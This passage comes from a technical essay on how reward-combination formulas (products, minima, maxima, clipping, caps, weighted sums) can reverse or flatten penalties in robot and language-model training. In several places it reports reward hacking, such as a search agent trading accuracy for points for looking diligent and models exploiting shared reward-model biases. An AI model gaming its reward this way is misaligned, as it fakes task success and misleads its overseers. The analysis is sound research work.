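The safety factor shrinks the penalty as well as the gain. The derivative of the score with respect to $d$ is $p - g$, so when the penalty exceeds the gain, a worse violation raises the score.

| | $d = 0$ | $d = 0.25$ | $d = 0.5$ | $d = 1$ |
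|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, penalty 3 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Gain 3, penalty 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first row shows a sign reversal, and the second shows the behavior the designer intended. For the robot, breaking a soft limit, such as the speed limit, can raise $d$ to at most 0.25. Falling over or hitting the ground with anything but the feet breaks a hard limit, which can raise $d$ to at most 1.

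Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues argue that a robot that breaks a limit is "rewarded twice over", because it keeps the benefit of the violation and receives a smaller penalty. But the factor $d$ reduces the benefit too, so within a single step, further violation increases the total reward only if the penalty is larger than the gain. Their better point is that the same behaviour can both incur penalties and break limits. A leg movement violent enough to exceed the torque limit also uses a lot of power, so the penalty tends to be large when $d$ shrinks it.

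### What the robot stands to lose

The single-step calculation leaves out future reward, which can favor the opposite choice. If $V$ is the discounted value of everything the robot would earn after the current step, its choice depends on $(1-d)(g - p + V)$.

Suppose again that the gain is 1 and the penalty 3. If $V$ is 10, the total is 8 without a violation and 4 with a violation at $d = 0.5$. The violation improves the current step by 1 but reduces future reward by 5, so a robot that looks ahead will avoid it. If $V$ is −10, the total is −12 without a violation and −6 with it, so the robot has even more reason to break the limit than it did when we considered only the single step.

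With the discount factor of 0.99 that Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use, a robot that receives a reward of 0.1 per step has a discounted future reward of about 10, enough to outweigh an occasional bad step. An untrained robot flails about and rarely completes the task, so under ordinary penalties its expected future reward could well be negative, and breaking a limit would then make it less negative. The reversal is therefore most likely to matter early in training, or on tasks so hard that penalties outweigh gains for a long time.

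### Writing penalties as rewards

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve the problem by making every term of the reward zero or above. They reward low power use where others would penalise high power use. For the legs, the term is

$$0.5\, e^{-P/450},$$

where $P$ is the power in watts. It equals 0.5 at no power and 0.18 at 450 watts, and it approaches zero without going below it. They treat arm power and jerky movements in the same way, and they rescale a measure of stability that could be negative so that it runs from 0 to 1.

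If the total reward $r$ is never negative, increasing $d$ never raises $(1-d)\,r$, because the derivative with respect to $d$ is $-r$. Future reward can't be negative either, so the agent never has negative reward to escape through a violation. In the worked example, replacing the penalty of 3 with $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, would give the robot a score of 1.05 without a violation and 0.52 at $d = 0.5$.

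The repair removes the sign reversal but has drawbacks. At $d = 1$ the robot still scores 0 however much power it uses, although 0 is now the worst possible score. The exponential also flattens as power use rises. The first 450 watts of leg power lower the reward by 0.316 and the fifth 450 watts by 0.006, whereas a linear penalty would lower it equally each time. Finally, a robot that stands still receives up to 1.15 for saving power and moving smoothly, so the task weight of 5 has to be large enough to make moving worthwhile.

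No experiment tests the repair. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained one robot with all the limits and three with some removed, but none with ordinary penalties for comparison. Without any soft limits, the robot exceeded the knee torque limit 13.92% of the time, against 0.006% with them, so the limits clearly affect behaviour. The derivation shows that ordinary penalties can reward violations, but nobody has measured how often a trained robot would exploit this.

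Keeping rewards at zero or above doesn't guarantee monotonicity. The robot's position score is $e^{-\text{error}/\sigma}$, and the width $\sigma$ shrinks in jumps as the gripper gets closer, to make the score more sensitive. At an error of 10 centimetres, $\sigma$ is 15 centimetres and the score is 0.51, but at 9 centimetres, $\sigma$ is 5 centimetres and the score is 0.17. The score doesn't return to 0.51 until the error is below 1.7 centimetres. The paper acknowledges that a smoothly changing width would restore monotonicity. Yet the trained robot still learned to approach its target. On easy terrain it ended 3.22 centimetres away on average, although the position score is higher at 10 centimetres. This may be because the score always rises towards the target between the jumps.

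### The repetition penalty

Widely used software for language models contained a much simpler version of the same mistake. To choose the next token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every candidate a score, which can be positive or negative. A token's probability is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. In 2019 Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce released the language model CTRL. To stop it from repeating itself, they proposed dividing each previously used token's score by a constant, and recommended a value of about 1.2.

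Dividing a score by 1.2 lowers it if it is positive, but raises it if it is negative, because the result is closer to zero. A token with a negative score therefore became more likely to appear again once it had already appeared. Hugging Face's Transformers library at first copied the division, but its developers later changed the code to divide positive scores and multiply negative ones.

| Original score | Always divide by 1.2 | Divide if positive, multiply if negative |
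|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | **−2.5** | −3.6 |

Bold marks the reversal. Moving from −3 to −2.5 multiplies the token's probability relative to tokens that have not appeared by 1.65, while moving to −3.6 multiplies it by 0.55.

The fix restores the direction of the penalty, but its size still depends on where zero falls on the score scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities before the penalty unchanged, but it changes how strongly the penalty acts on each token. A repeated token with a score of 0 gets no penalty. Subtracting a fixed amount from the scores of repeated tokens would avoid both problems.

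### Long wrong answers

Division by length weakens a penalty in GRPO, the training method that compares each answer with others to the same question. In its original form, GRPO divides an answer's contribution to the training objective by the number of tokens in the answer. Each token then receives a push proportional to

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|},$$

where $A_i$ is the answer's advantage and $|o_i|$ is its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 pushes each of its tokens down by 0.01 if it is 100 tokens long, and by only 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long.

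Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that dividing by answer length favours short answers when they are correct, because each token gets a larger push upwards. It also favours long answers when they are wrong, because the penalty on each token is smaller. Wrong answers of any length still become less likely, so the sign of the penalty isn't reversed.

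They compared GRPO with a version they called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had mostly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, the growth in length slowed along with the reward, and wrong answers were much shorter. This result suggests that the GRPO formula accounts for part of the growth in length, which researchers had often taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason more deeply. Because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of dividing by length alone, though the change in wrong answers is what the formula predicts.

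### Correctness gates

Some products of rewards are safe because one factor acts as a gate, so the agent earns credit for good conduct only if it also gets the answer right. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent that needed such a gate. The agent was a language model with 4 billion parameters that answered questions by searching a collection of documents. Verma first rewarded it for correctness alone, then switched to a weighted sum of several terms when its progress stalled. The new reward added points for overlap with the correct answer and for basing the answer on retrieved text, and deducted points for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands.

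By about step 1,000 of training, the agent's score had risen to around 0.50 because it was getting points for looking diligent, but its accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the limit on answer length was to blame and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma then changed the formula to

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B,$$

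where $F$ is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, $B$ is the total of all the other terms, and $\sigma(F) = 1/(1+e^{-F})$. The gate $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at $F = 0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the agent then stopped trading accuracy for points. In a later comparison, an agent without the gate survived training but did worse than one with it. An agent rewarded for overlap alone collapsed and flooded the search tool with queries. This is direct evidence from trained agents, though it comes from one project with one small model.

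The gate also discounts penalties, because $B$ contains them. A completely wrong answer scores 0 after one search or after twenty identical ones, so the agent isn't penalized for repetition when it fails completely. Large penalties can make a perfect answer score lower than a completely wrong one. If $B$ is −2, the perfect answer scores $1 - 1.46 = -0.46$ and the wrong one scores 0. The designer can prevent this by choosing weights that keep $B$ above −1. Verma also warns that if the agent almost never answers correctly, it learns nothing from the gated terms.

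Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, put only non-negative terms behind the gate. They trained models to answer questions about images, and compared the steps of each answer with those of a checked solution. The reward is

$$R = 0.10\,f + 0.25\,c + 0.75\,c\,s\,(1 + 0.15\,k).$$

Here $s$ is the share of steps that match, and the other letters are 0 or 1: $f$ is 1 if the formatting is correct, $c$ if the final answer is correct, and $k$ if the last step agrees with the final answer. An answer whose steps all match but whose conclusion is wrong scores at most 0.10. Without the gate it could score 0.96, far more than the 0.35 for a correct answer whose steps follow a different route. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points on average over the original models, but none of their experiments removes the gate, so the gate's share of the gain is unknown. Their training objective still divides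 by the length of the answer.

### Keeping every factor above zero

A designer who wants to penalise several faults by multiplication has to stop any factor from becoming negative. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, do this for mathematical reasoning. A wrong answer scores 0. For a correct answer, a second language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, backtracking or erroneous, and the score is

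$$Q = u \cdot \prod_{k} (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 0.5\ln(N+1)}.$$

Here $u$ is the share of useful steps, $r_k$ is the share of steps with fault $k$, and $N$ is the number of steps. The weights $\lambda_k$ range from 0.05 for mechanical steps to 0.40 for erroneous ones, so even an answer made up entirely of erroneous steps has a penalty factor of 0.6.

Suppose a correct answer has ten steps, of which six are useful, two redundant and two erroneous. Its score is $0.6 \times 0.96 \times 0.92 \times 0.455 = 0.24$. If the two errors became useful steps, the score would rise to 0.35. Now suppose both penalty weights were 3, and half the steps were redundant and the other half erroneous. Each penalty factor would be −0.5, but their product would be 0.25 because the negative signs cancel. Keeping every weight below 1 prevents this.

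An earlier stage of the same training uses a stricter product. It splits a hard problem into sub-questions, and an answer to one of them earns credit only if all the earlier ones are right. With four sub-questions, a model that gets only the third wrong earns 0.25 for the first two and nothing for the fourth or for a correct final answer. This discourages lucky guesses, but it creates a flat region, because nothing after the first mistake changes the reward.

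Liu and colleagues compared their product with simpler rewards, starting each time from the same partly trained model. That model averaged 65.86% on four tests of mathematics and science. Training on the product raised its accuracy to 66.35% and cut the average answer from 6,948 tokens to 5,815. Training with a penalty on overlong answers reduced accuracy to 59.81% and cut the average answer only to 6,424 tokens. The product did better, but multiplication may not be the reason, because the product also grades individual steps. Leaving out the share of useful steps reduced accuracy to 58.81%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from including it.

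### Multiplying by length

The closest comparison between adding and multiplying comes from Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They wanted shorter answers without a loss of quality, and multiplied the reward $R$ by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat{R} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the answer, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly length lowers the score. For mathematics they used $\alpha = 0.33$, so a correct answer of average length scores 0.75 and one twice as long scores 0.60. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length.

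If the length term is added to the reward instead, a short answer gets some reward even when it is wrong. In a group where every answer is wrong, the shortest gets a positive advantage, so the model learns to give short, wrong answers. If the terms are multiplied, every answer in that group scores 0 and the model learns nothing from it. When Li and colleagues trained models both ways, the additive version quickly shortened its answers and lost task reward at every strength of the length term they tried, while the multiplied version kept improving.

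The product gave higher scores and shorter answers than plain GRPO. On a 2024 mathematics competition, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 57.1% with plain GRPO, using 11,079 tokens per answer, and 60.1% with the product, using 7,923. On a chat benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 with plain GRPO and 92.8 with the product, with answers half as long. For chat, $\alpha$ was only 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length lost about a tenth of a percent more of its reward than an average one. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, even that small difference can push the model substantially toward shorter answers.

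When rewards are simply 0 or 1, multiplication has no special advantage, because Li and colleagues show that adding a length penalty only to correct answers can give exactly the same scores. In their tests, one earlier method of that kind scored 76.0% and 60.5% at two penalty strengths on a set of mathematics problems where the product reached 88.7%. They attribute the gap to the method's dividing by the standard deviation of lengths in the group, which is tiny on easy problems, so a few extra words bring a large penalty. The choice between addition and multiplication matters more when rewards vary continuously, as they do in chat. The additive version then needs a cut-off to decide which answers are good enough to penalise for length, and every cut-off they tried did worse than plain GRPO.

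The product works only if $R$ is never negative, but a reward model's raw scores often are negative. With $\alpha = 0.33$, a bad answer with a raw score of −3 would get −2.26 at average length and −1.81 at twice that length, so the model would learn to make bad answers longer. Li and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the score of a reference answer and passing the difference through a curve that runs from 0 to 1. They say this step is for training stability and do not mention the sign. A developer who copied the length factor without the curve would reintroduce the reversal.

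Even with positive rewards, a correct answer can end up with a negative advantage. For example, six of eight answers might be correct and 1,000 tokens long, one correct and 3,000 tokens long, and one wrong and 1,000 tokens long. The short correct answers score 0.79, the long one 0.56 and the wrong one 0, for an average of 0.66. The long correct answer therefore has an advantage of −0.38, and training makes it less likely. It still ranks above the wrong answer, which has an advantage of −2.37.

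Li and colleagues argue that when nearly all answers in a group are correct, no $\alpha$ is small enough to prevent this. Their proof treats the group's average as the average of its correct answers, so strictly it applies only when every answer is correct. In the example, $\alpha = 0.05$ would give the long correct answer 0.89 against an average of 0.83, so its advantage would be positive. In practice, they choose the largest $\alpha$ at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always has an advantage of zero or above. They also drop groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward.

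## Minima, maxima and clipping

The minimum, the maximum and a cut-off at zero have no sign reversal, but all three have flat regions, where a channel can get worse without lowering the score. If an agent can gain something by letting that happen, the score gives it no incentive to prevent it.

If the score is the minimum across channels, gains elsewhere can't make up for a severe harm in the worst channel. But as the middle column of the table shows, changes in the other channels don't affect the score unless one of them becomes the worst.

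| Values | Minimum | Minimum + 0.01 × sum |
|---|---|---|
| (6, −5) | −5 | −4.99 |
| (0, −5) | −5 | −5.05 |
| (−4, −5) | −5 | −5.09 |
| (−4, −4.9) | **−4.9** | **−4.989** |

Over the first three rows, the first channel falls from 6 to −4 while the minimum stays at −5. With a dozen channels, eleven could fall together without changing the minimum. The last row is more worrying, since an agent that maximises the minimum will lower the first channel from 6 to −4 if that raises the second by just 0.1.

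Wierzbicki describes such results as only *weakly efficient*, meaning that no available option improves every channel at once, though some option may improve one channel without worsening the others. If (6, −5) and (−4, −5) are the only options, maximising the minimum may return either. He reports that this often happens in practice, particularly with linear models, and concludes that the max-min approach "should be used with extreme care, if at all".

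The usual repair is to add a small multiple of the sum to the minimum, as Wierzbicki did in his achievement functions. A multiplier of 0.01 separates the first three rows, but (−4, −4.9) still narrowly beats (6, −5). With a multiplier of 0.1, (6, −5) wins by −4.9 to −5.79.

GRPO can make this small term much stronger than the designer intended. If a group contains only (6, −5) and (−4, −5), the plain minimum gives both an advantage of zero. Adding the small term gives them scores of −4.99 and −5.09, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that gap into advantages of 0.71 and −0.71. In a group whose minima differ widely, the same term has almost no effect.

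### Which channel is the worst?

The minimum compares channels, so its result depends on their units. Suppose a delivery robot arrives 30 minutes late and injures one pedestrian, and its channel values are (−30, −1). The minimum is −30, and the robot could injure 29 more people without lowering its score. If the designer measures the delay in hours, the values are (−0.5, −1) and the minimum is −1, from the injury.

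Wierzbicki rescales every objective before combining them, so that the result doesn't depend on whether delays are measured in minutes or hours. The scale runs from the best attainable value to the *nadir*, the worst value that the objective takes among Pareto optimal outcomes. The nadir can be hard to compute. A simple estimate is the worst value found when optimising each of the other objectives, but with more than two objectives this can be too optimistic, so he suggests widening the range by a somewhat arbitrary amount. Rescaling also treats the longest delay in its range as exactly as bad as the largest number of injuries in its range, a moral judgement that nobody has made explicitly.

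Reward models add a further problem, because their scores have no natural zero. Adding any constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves its fit to the data unchanged. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that if several reward models have different constants, the minimum and median of their scores are "meaningless". Suppose model A gives two answers scores of 1 and 2, and model B gives them 2 and 0. The minima are 1 and 0, so the first answer wins. If model B's scores were both 5 higher, the minima would be 1 and 2, and the second answer would win, although each model would still rank the answers the same way.

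Eisenstein and colleagues deal with this during training by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, standardise each judge's scores on separate data, but warn that this doesn't remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. These offsets don't matter in their analysis, which uses the average, because they shift the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, but they can change which answer wins when the minimum is used.

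### The lowest score from several reward models

Developers also use the minimum when all the channels estimate the same thing. They train several reward models on the same human judgements and give each answer the lowest of its scores. A language model then can't get a high reward for an answer that one reward model overrates, as long as another rates it correctly. The flat region matters less here, since the scores it hides are further estimates of the same quality and not measures of harm to someone else.

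Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to study this for language models. They were looking for *overoptimization*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. To avoid the expense of human judges, they measured real quality with a reward model of 7 billion parameters. They also used this model to label pairs of answers, and in one version of the experiment they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained five much smaller reward models, identical except for their random seeds, on these labels and used them to steer a language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

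One steering method was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Coste and colleagues generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum did not. Both rules improved final quality over a typical single reward model, by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones.

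The minimum was less effective when they trained the language model with PPO. It reduced overoptimization but stopped it only with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a more cautious conclusion. They compared ensembles of five reward models that shared their pretraining with ensembles of five separately pretrained ones. In one test, the ensembles chose the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary outputs of the language model that wrote them. Summaries chosen by averaging separately pretrained models won 90% of these comparisons, against 87.3% for models with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Taking the minimum worked slightly better than averaging on summaries when the reward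 models were small, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it inferior to the other rules overall.

No rule stopped the language model from exploiting mistakes that all five reward models made. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness on the average score, about half its answers turned into lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. They used the average in these tests, but every member of the ensemble favoured the same features, so the minimum would have favoured them too. If reward model $i$ gives an answer of true quality $q$ a score of $q + c + u_i$, where $c$ is an error that all the models share and $u_i$ is its own error, then

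$$\min_i\,(q + c + u_i) = q + c + \min_i u_i.$$

Both the minimum and the average reduce the influence of the judges' individual errors but leave their shared error untouched. According to Afrin and Shihab's formula, averaging five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to averaging 1.67 independent judges, and adding more judges can never raise that number above 2. They also proved that no calculation on the judges' scores can reveal a shared error, because a better answer could have produced the same scores. Detecting one requires an outside check, such as a program that verifies answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar result for training, where enlarging an ensemble with a shared bias leads to the policy that is optimal for the biased reward.

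### A penalty for disagreement

Coste and colleagues tested another cautious rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

$$S = \bar{R} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

Subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance of the $k$ rewards from their mean did about as well as taking the minimum, but unlike the minimum, it can reverse the sign of a reward. Its derivative with respect to $R_i$ is $\frac{1}{k}\big(1 - 2\lambda(R_i - \bar{R})\big)$, which is negative when $R_i$ exceeds the average by more than $1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value used for best-of-n sampling, scores of (5, 0) give −0.63 and scores of (−0.5, −0.5) give −0.5, so the outcome that is worse on both rewards ranks higher.

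A formula that penalizes differences between scores is defensible for an ensemble, because one very high score among low ones is probably a mistake. Williams applied the same formula to separate principles, where a high score on one isn't evidence of error. An answer could then score better by becoming less factual, if that brought its factuality score closer to its other scores.

### Max-min training for groups and principles

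A single reward model trained on everybody's comparisons averages their preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplied. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on how badly a language model trained this way serves a given group. The bound rises as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. They demonstrated the problem with film reviews, where the majority wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted brevity. The trained model wrote very positive text but did not favour brevity.

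Their alternative sorts the comparisons into groups, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. The table compares this rule with a weighted average for an 80% majority and a 20% minority. Bold marks the highest score in each column.

| Policy | Majority, minority | Weighted average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2) | **6.8** | 2 |
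| B | (5, 4) | 4.8 | **4** |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | **4** |

Taking the minimum protects the minority by rejecting policy A. But it scores B and C equally, although C is worse for the majority and no better for anyone. Adding the sum with a small weight would again help, because it would break the tie in favor of B.

A reward model's arbitrary zero is harder to deal with. Adding 4 to all the minority's scores would fit its comparisons equally well, but the minima would become 6, 5 and 4, so the rule would choose policy A. Max-min training needs a way to compare how well off different groups are, which comparisons within each group don't provide. Chakraborty and colleagues report better results than existing methods on GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model, but these results don't settle whether the reward models identified the worst-off group correctly.

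Williams compared rules, including the minimum, for combining scores across principles instead of people, using judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo. On a test set with human labels, the combined scores predicted people's choices about equally well under every rule, and better than a single reward model did. A head-to-head comparison of trained models also found no clear difference between rules, but it used only GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019.

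This result may be partly due to correlations between the principles, some of which Williams found to be fairly strong. If an answer that does well on one principle tends to do well on the others, the minimum and the average will mostly rank answers alike. The rules differ most when one channel gains at the expense of another, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where objectives conflict.

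### The maximum, over channels and over time

Under the minimum, a channel can fall without changing the score only until it reaches the value of the worst channel. Under the maximum, every channel except the best can fall without limit and leave the score unchanged. Harm to the best channel lowers the score no further than the second-best value. If the values are (6, 5) and the first channel falls to −100, the score drops only from 6 to 5.

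Some designers take the maximum over time instead of over channels. An agent normally adds up its rewards over an episode, but Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, show how to train it on other summaries that it can compute one reward at a time. For the discounted maximum, the calculation is

$$\max\nolimits_\gamma[r_1, r_2, \ldots] = \max\big(r_1,\; \gamma \cdot \max\nolimits_\gamma[r_2, r_3, \ldots]\big).$$

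They illustrate the effect with three routes. The first collects rewards of 1, 3 and 5, the second 4 and 4, and the third 0 and 6. The sum favours the first route, the minimum favours the second, and the maximum favours the third.

In one experiment, an agent crosses a small grid. Each move carries a penalty of between 1 and 10, and reaching the goal earns 10. Under the discounted maximum with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that reaches the goal in five moves scores $10 \times 0.9^4 = 6.56$, however large the penalties on the first four moves. At the start, the two moves that lead towards the goal are worth −0.7 and −1.3 under the discounted sum, but both are worth 6.6 under the discounted maximum, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one with smaller penalties.

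The same rule caused trouble in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent must land a spacecraft gently. An agent trained on the discounted sum learned a smooth descent. The one trained on the maximum pursued high momentary rewards and fired its engines aggressively, which according to Tang and colleagues makes hard landings and failure more likely. Their description is based on four training runs and doesn't include a crash rate. An agent trained on the sum plus the maximum flew much like the one trained on the sum alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this similarity to the task, in which high peaks and high totals go together, but the formula also helps, because adding the sum means that every step's reward affects the objective again.

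The minimum over time produced a cautious descent, though in the sample flight the craft was still in the air when the episode ended at 33 seconds. The minimum also has a flat region, because once an agent has had one step at −5, it can take any number of steps at −4 without lowering its score.

The maximum is a sensible rule when failures do no harm and only the best result will be used. Tang and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where researchers want the most effective compound and can discard the rest. The maximum is a poor rule for landing a spacecraft, because a failed landing can't be discarded.

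### Cutting the total off at zero

Some designers create a flat region deliberately. Legged Gym, ETH Zurich's training code for walking robots, has a setting called `only_positive_rewards` that replaces a negative total reward with zero. According to a comment in the code, this avoids problems with early termination. A robot that loses reward at every step can stop its losses by falling over, which ends the episode. With the setting on, no step scores below zero, so the robot gains nothing by falling.

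The drawback of clipping is that every step with a negative total scores 0. A step with a gain of 1 and penalties of 3 scores the same as one with a gain of 1 and penalties of 300. The code applies the cut-off before adding any termination penalty, so the robot can still lose reward for falling, but further penalties for things like violent movements or excessive torque have no effect once the total reaches zero.

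The code clips each step separately, and the agent then adds up the clipped rewards. This can make it prefer a much worse course of action:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum | Sum after clipping each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.8** | 0.8 |
| Violent | −10 | 1 | −9 | **1** |

The robot scores higher if it concentrates its harm in one terrible step and collects a good reward on the next. The function $\max(0, r)$ is convex, so like the norms it favours extremes over balance. A designer who checked only for monotonicity would miss this, because making any single step worse never raises the score. The preference follows from the formula, but measuring how often trained robots act on it would require an experiment.

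Clipping can also slow learning at the start. An untrained robot moves badly, so most of its steps may score zero, and the reward then doesn't distinguish slightly better steps from slightly worse ones. Xiong and Singh suspected the same problem when they replaced negative rewards with zero in language models. The exponential terms that Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues used for their lunar robot also keep the reward from going negative, but still fall as the robot uses more power.

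### Where a cap on penalties bites

A designer can also limit the total of the penalties. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, did this when they trained a language model with 124 billion parameters to write small interactive web applications. Each task came with a *rubric*, a list of separate requirements. Another language model read the code and reported which requirements it failed to meet. Code with an invalid format or serious syntax errors scored 0, and code that couldn't run scored 0.1. All other code scored

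$$R = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P), \qquad P = \min\Big(\sum_j p_j,\; 1 - \varepsilon\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the penalty for failing requirement $j$ and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number. The table gives the penalties. The number in brackets is how many faults of that kind it takes to reach the cap.

| Requirement | Missing | Broken | Works, with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 0.35 (3) | 0.25 (4) | 0.08 (13) |
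| Correct rule | 0.25 (4) | 0.12 (9) | 0.04 (25) |
| Visual effect | 0.15 (7) | 0.06 (17) | 0.02 (50) |

Three missing core features add up to 1.05, which is already over the cap. The third therefore costs slightly less than the first two, and a fourth costs nothing:

| Missing core features | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with the cap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
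| Reward without it | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.16 | −0.12 | −1.80 |

Jin and colleagues don't divide the penalty by the number of requirements, so long rubrics reach the cap more easily. An application with thirty core features scores 0.20 whether three are missing or all thirty are. They acknowledge in an appendix that further faults leave the reward unchanged once the penalty reaches the cap.

Without the cap, an application with four missing core features would score −0.12, less than the 0.1 for code that can't run at all, and the language model could raise its reward by making the program crash. The cap removes this sign reversal but creates a flat region where further faults don't lower the reward. A formula such as $0.2 + 0.8\,e^{-P}$, with no limit on $P$, would avoid both problems, since it stays above 0.2 and still falls with every fault.

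Faults beyond the cap can still affect training, because when an answer scores below its group's average, Jin and colleagues give up to three times the normal weight to the pieces of code that the judge blames for its faults. Training therefore corrects broken features more strongly even when they no longer lower the reward. This helps less with missing features, which carry the largest penalties, because there may be no faulty code to weight. If every answer in a group is at the cap, the advantages are all zero and the weights have no effect.

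One of their comparisons shows how much a large flat region in the reward can limit learning. They trained a version with an all-or-nothing reward, which gave 1 to an application that met every requirement and 0 to any other, so further faults after the first did not lower the reward. This version passed 27.00% of a benchmark's tests, hardly more than the 26.85% it passed before reinforcement learning. The graded reward raised this to 33.00%, and the extra weights on faulty code raised it to 41.25%. Both of the better versions kept the cap, so its separate effect is unknown.

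## Weighted sums and the harm they outweigh

A weighted sum has neither the sign reversals of norms and products nor the flat regions of the minimum and maximum. It multiplies each channel by a positive weight and adds the results:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = w_i > 0.$$

The weighted sum's derivative with respect to each channel is constant, so any harm lowers the score, and a severe harm lowers it more than a mild one. But no matter how severe the harm is, a large enough gain in another channel outweighs it.

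### The weight at which harm stops paying

If the first channel has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of $w$, then helping the first and harming the second, (6, −5), scores $6 - 5w$, and doing nothing scores 0. The two options tie at $w = 1.2$. Below that weight the agent harms the second channel, and above it the agent does nothing. If the weights have to add up to 1, the tie is where the second channel's weight is 6/11, or about 0.55.

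The next table adds three more options. Bold marks scores above 0, at which the agent prefers the option to doing nothing.

| Option | $w = 1$ | $w = 1.2$ | $w = 2$ | $w = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, −5) | **1** | 0 | −4 | −54 |
| (60, −50) | **10** | 0 | −40 | −540 |
| (60, −5) | **55** | **54** | **50** | 0 |
| (6, −1) | **5** | **4.8** | **4** | −6 |

A gain of $g$ outweighs a harm of $h$ whenever $g > wh$, where $w$ is the weight on harm. The fiftieth unit of harm lowers the total by the same amount as the first, unless the designer applies a nonlinear function to each channel before summing. The agent accepts a harm of 5 for a gain of 60 at any weight below 12. At a weight of 12, it also rejects a harm of 1 for a gain of 6, a trade that many designers would want it to make.

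If no gain exceeds $G$ and no harm is smaller than $h$, weighting harm by more than $G/h$ ensures that no gain can outweigh a harm. Such bounds often exist for language models, whose rewards may be 0 or 1. If a correct answer earns 1 point and good style earns at most 0.5, no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. Verma's search agent gave up accuracy for points for looking diligent. Verma argues that adjusting the weights only moves the problem, because the agent can always earn some of those points without being right. This is too strong as a claim about ranking, since a large enough weight on correctness would put every fully correct answer above every completely wrong one. It is more plausible as a claim about training, because GRPO doesn't preserve the weights.

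### How training can cancel a small weight

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that when no answer in a group earns the main reward, the answers differ only in the secondary reward, and GRPO cancels that reward's weight when it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight wrong answers, two of them short, a bonus for brevity gives each short answer an advantage of 1.62, whether the bonus is worth 1 point or 0.01. A small weight therefore gives no protection on questions the model can't yet answer.

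As with multiplied rewards, a correct answer can receive a negative advantage. *GDEPO* (2026) proves this for sums of correctness and other rewards. Suppose that correctness and brevity each earn 1 point, and a group contains two short correct answers, one long correct answer and one short wrong answer. Their totals are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The long correct answer gets an advantage of −0.87, the same as the wrong one, so training makes both less likely.

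Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, call this *advantage priority inversion*. They distinguish a primary objective, such as correctness, from an auxiliary one, such as brevity, which should only refine how the model achieves the first. If each objective has its own advantage, the additive rule is

$$A_{\text{sum}} = A_{\text{pri}} + \alpha A_{\text{aux}},$$

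where $\alpha$ is the weight on the auxiliary objective. The sum has the opposite sign to the primary advantage when two conditions hold together:

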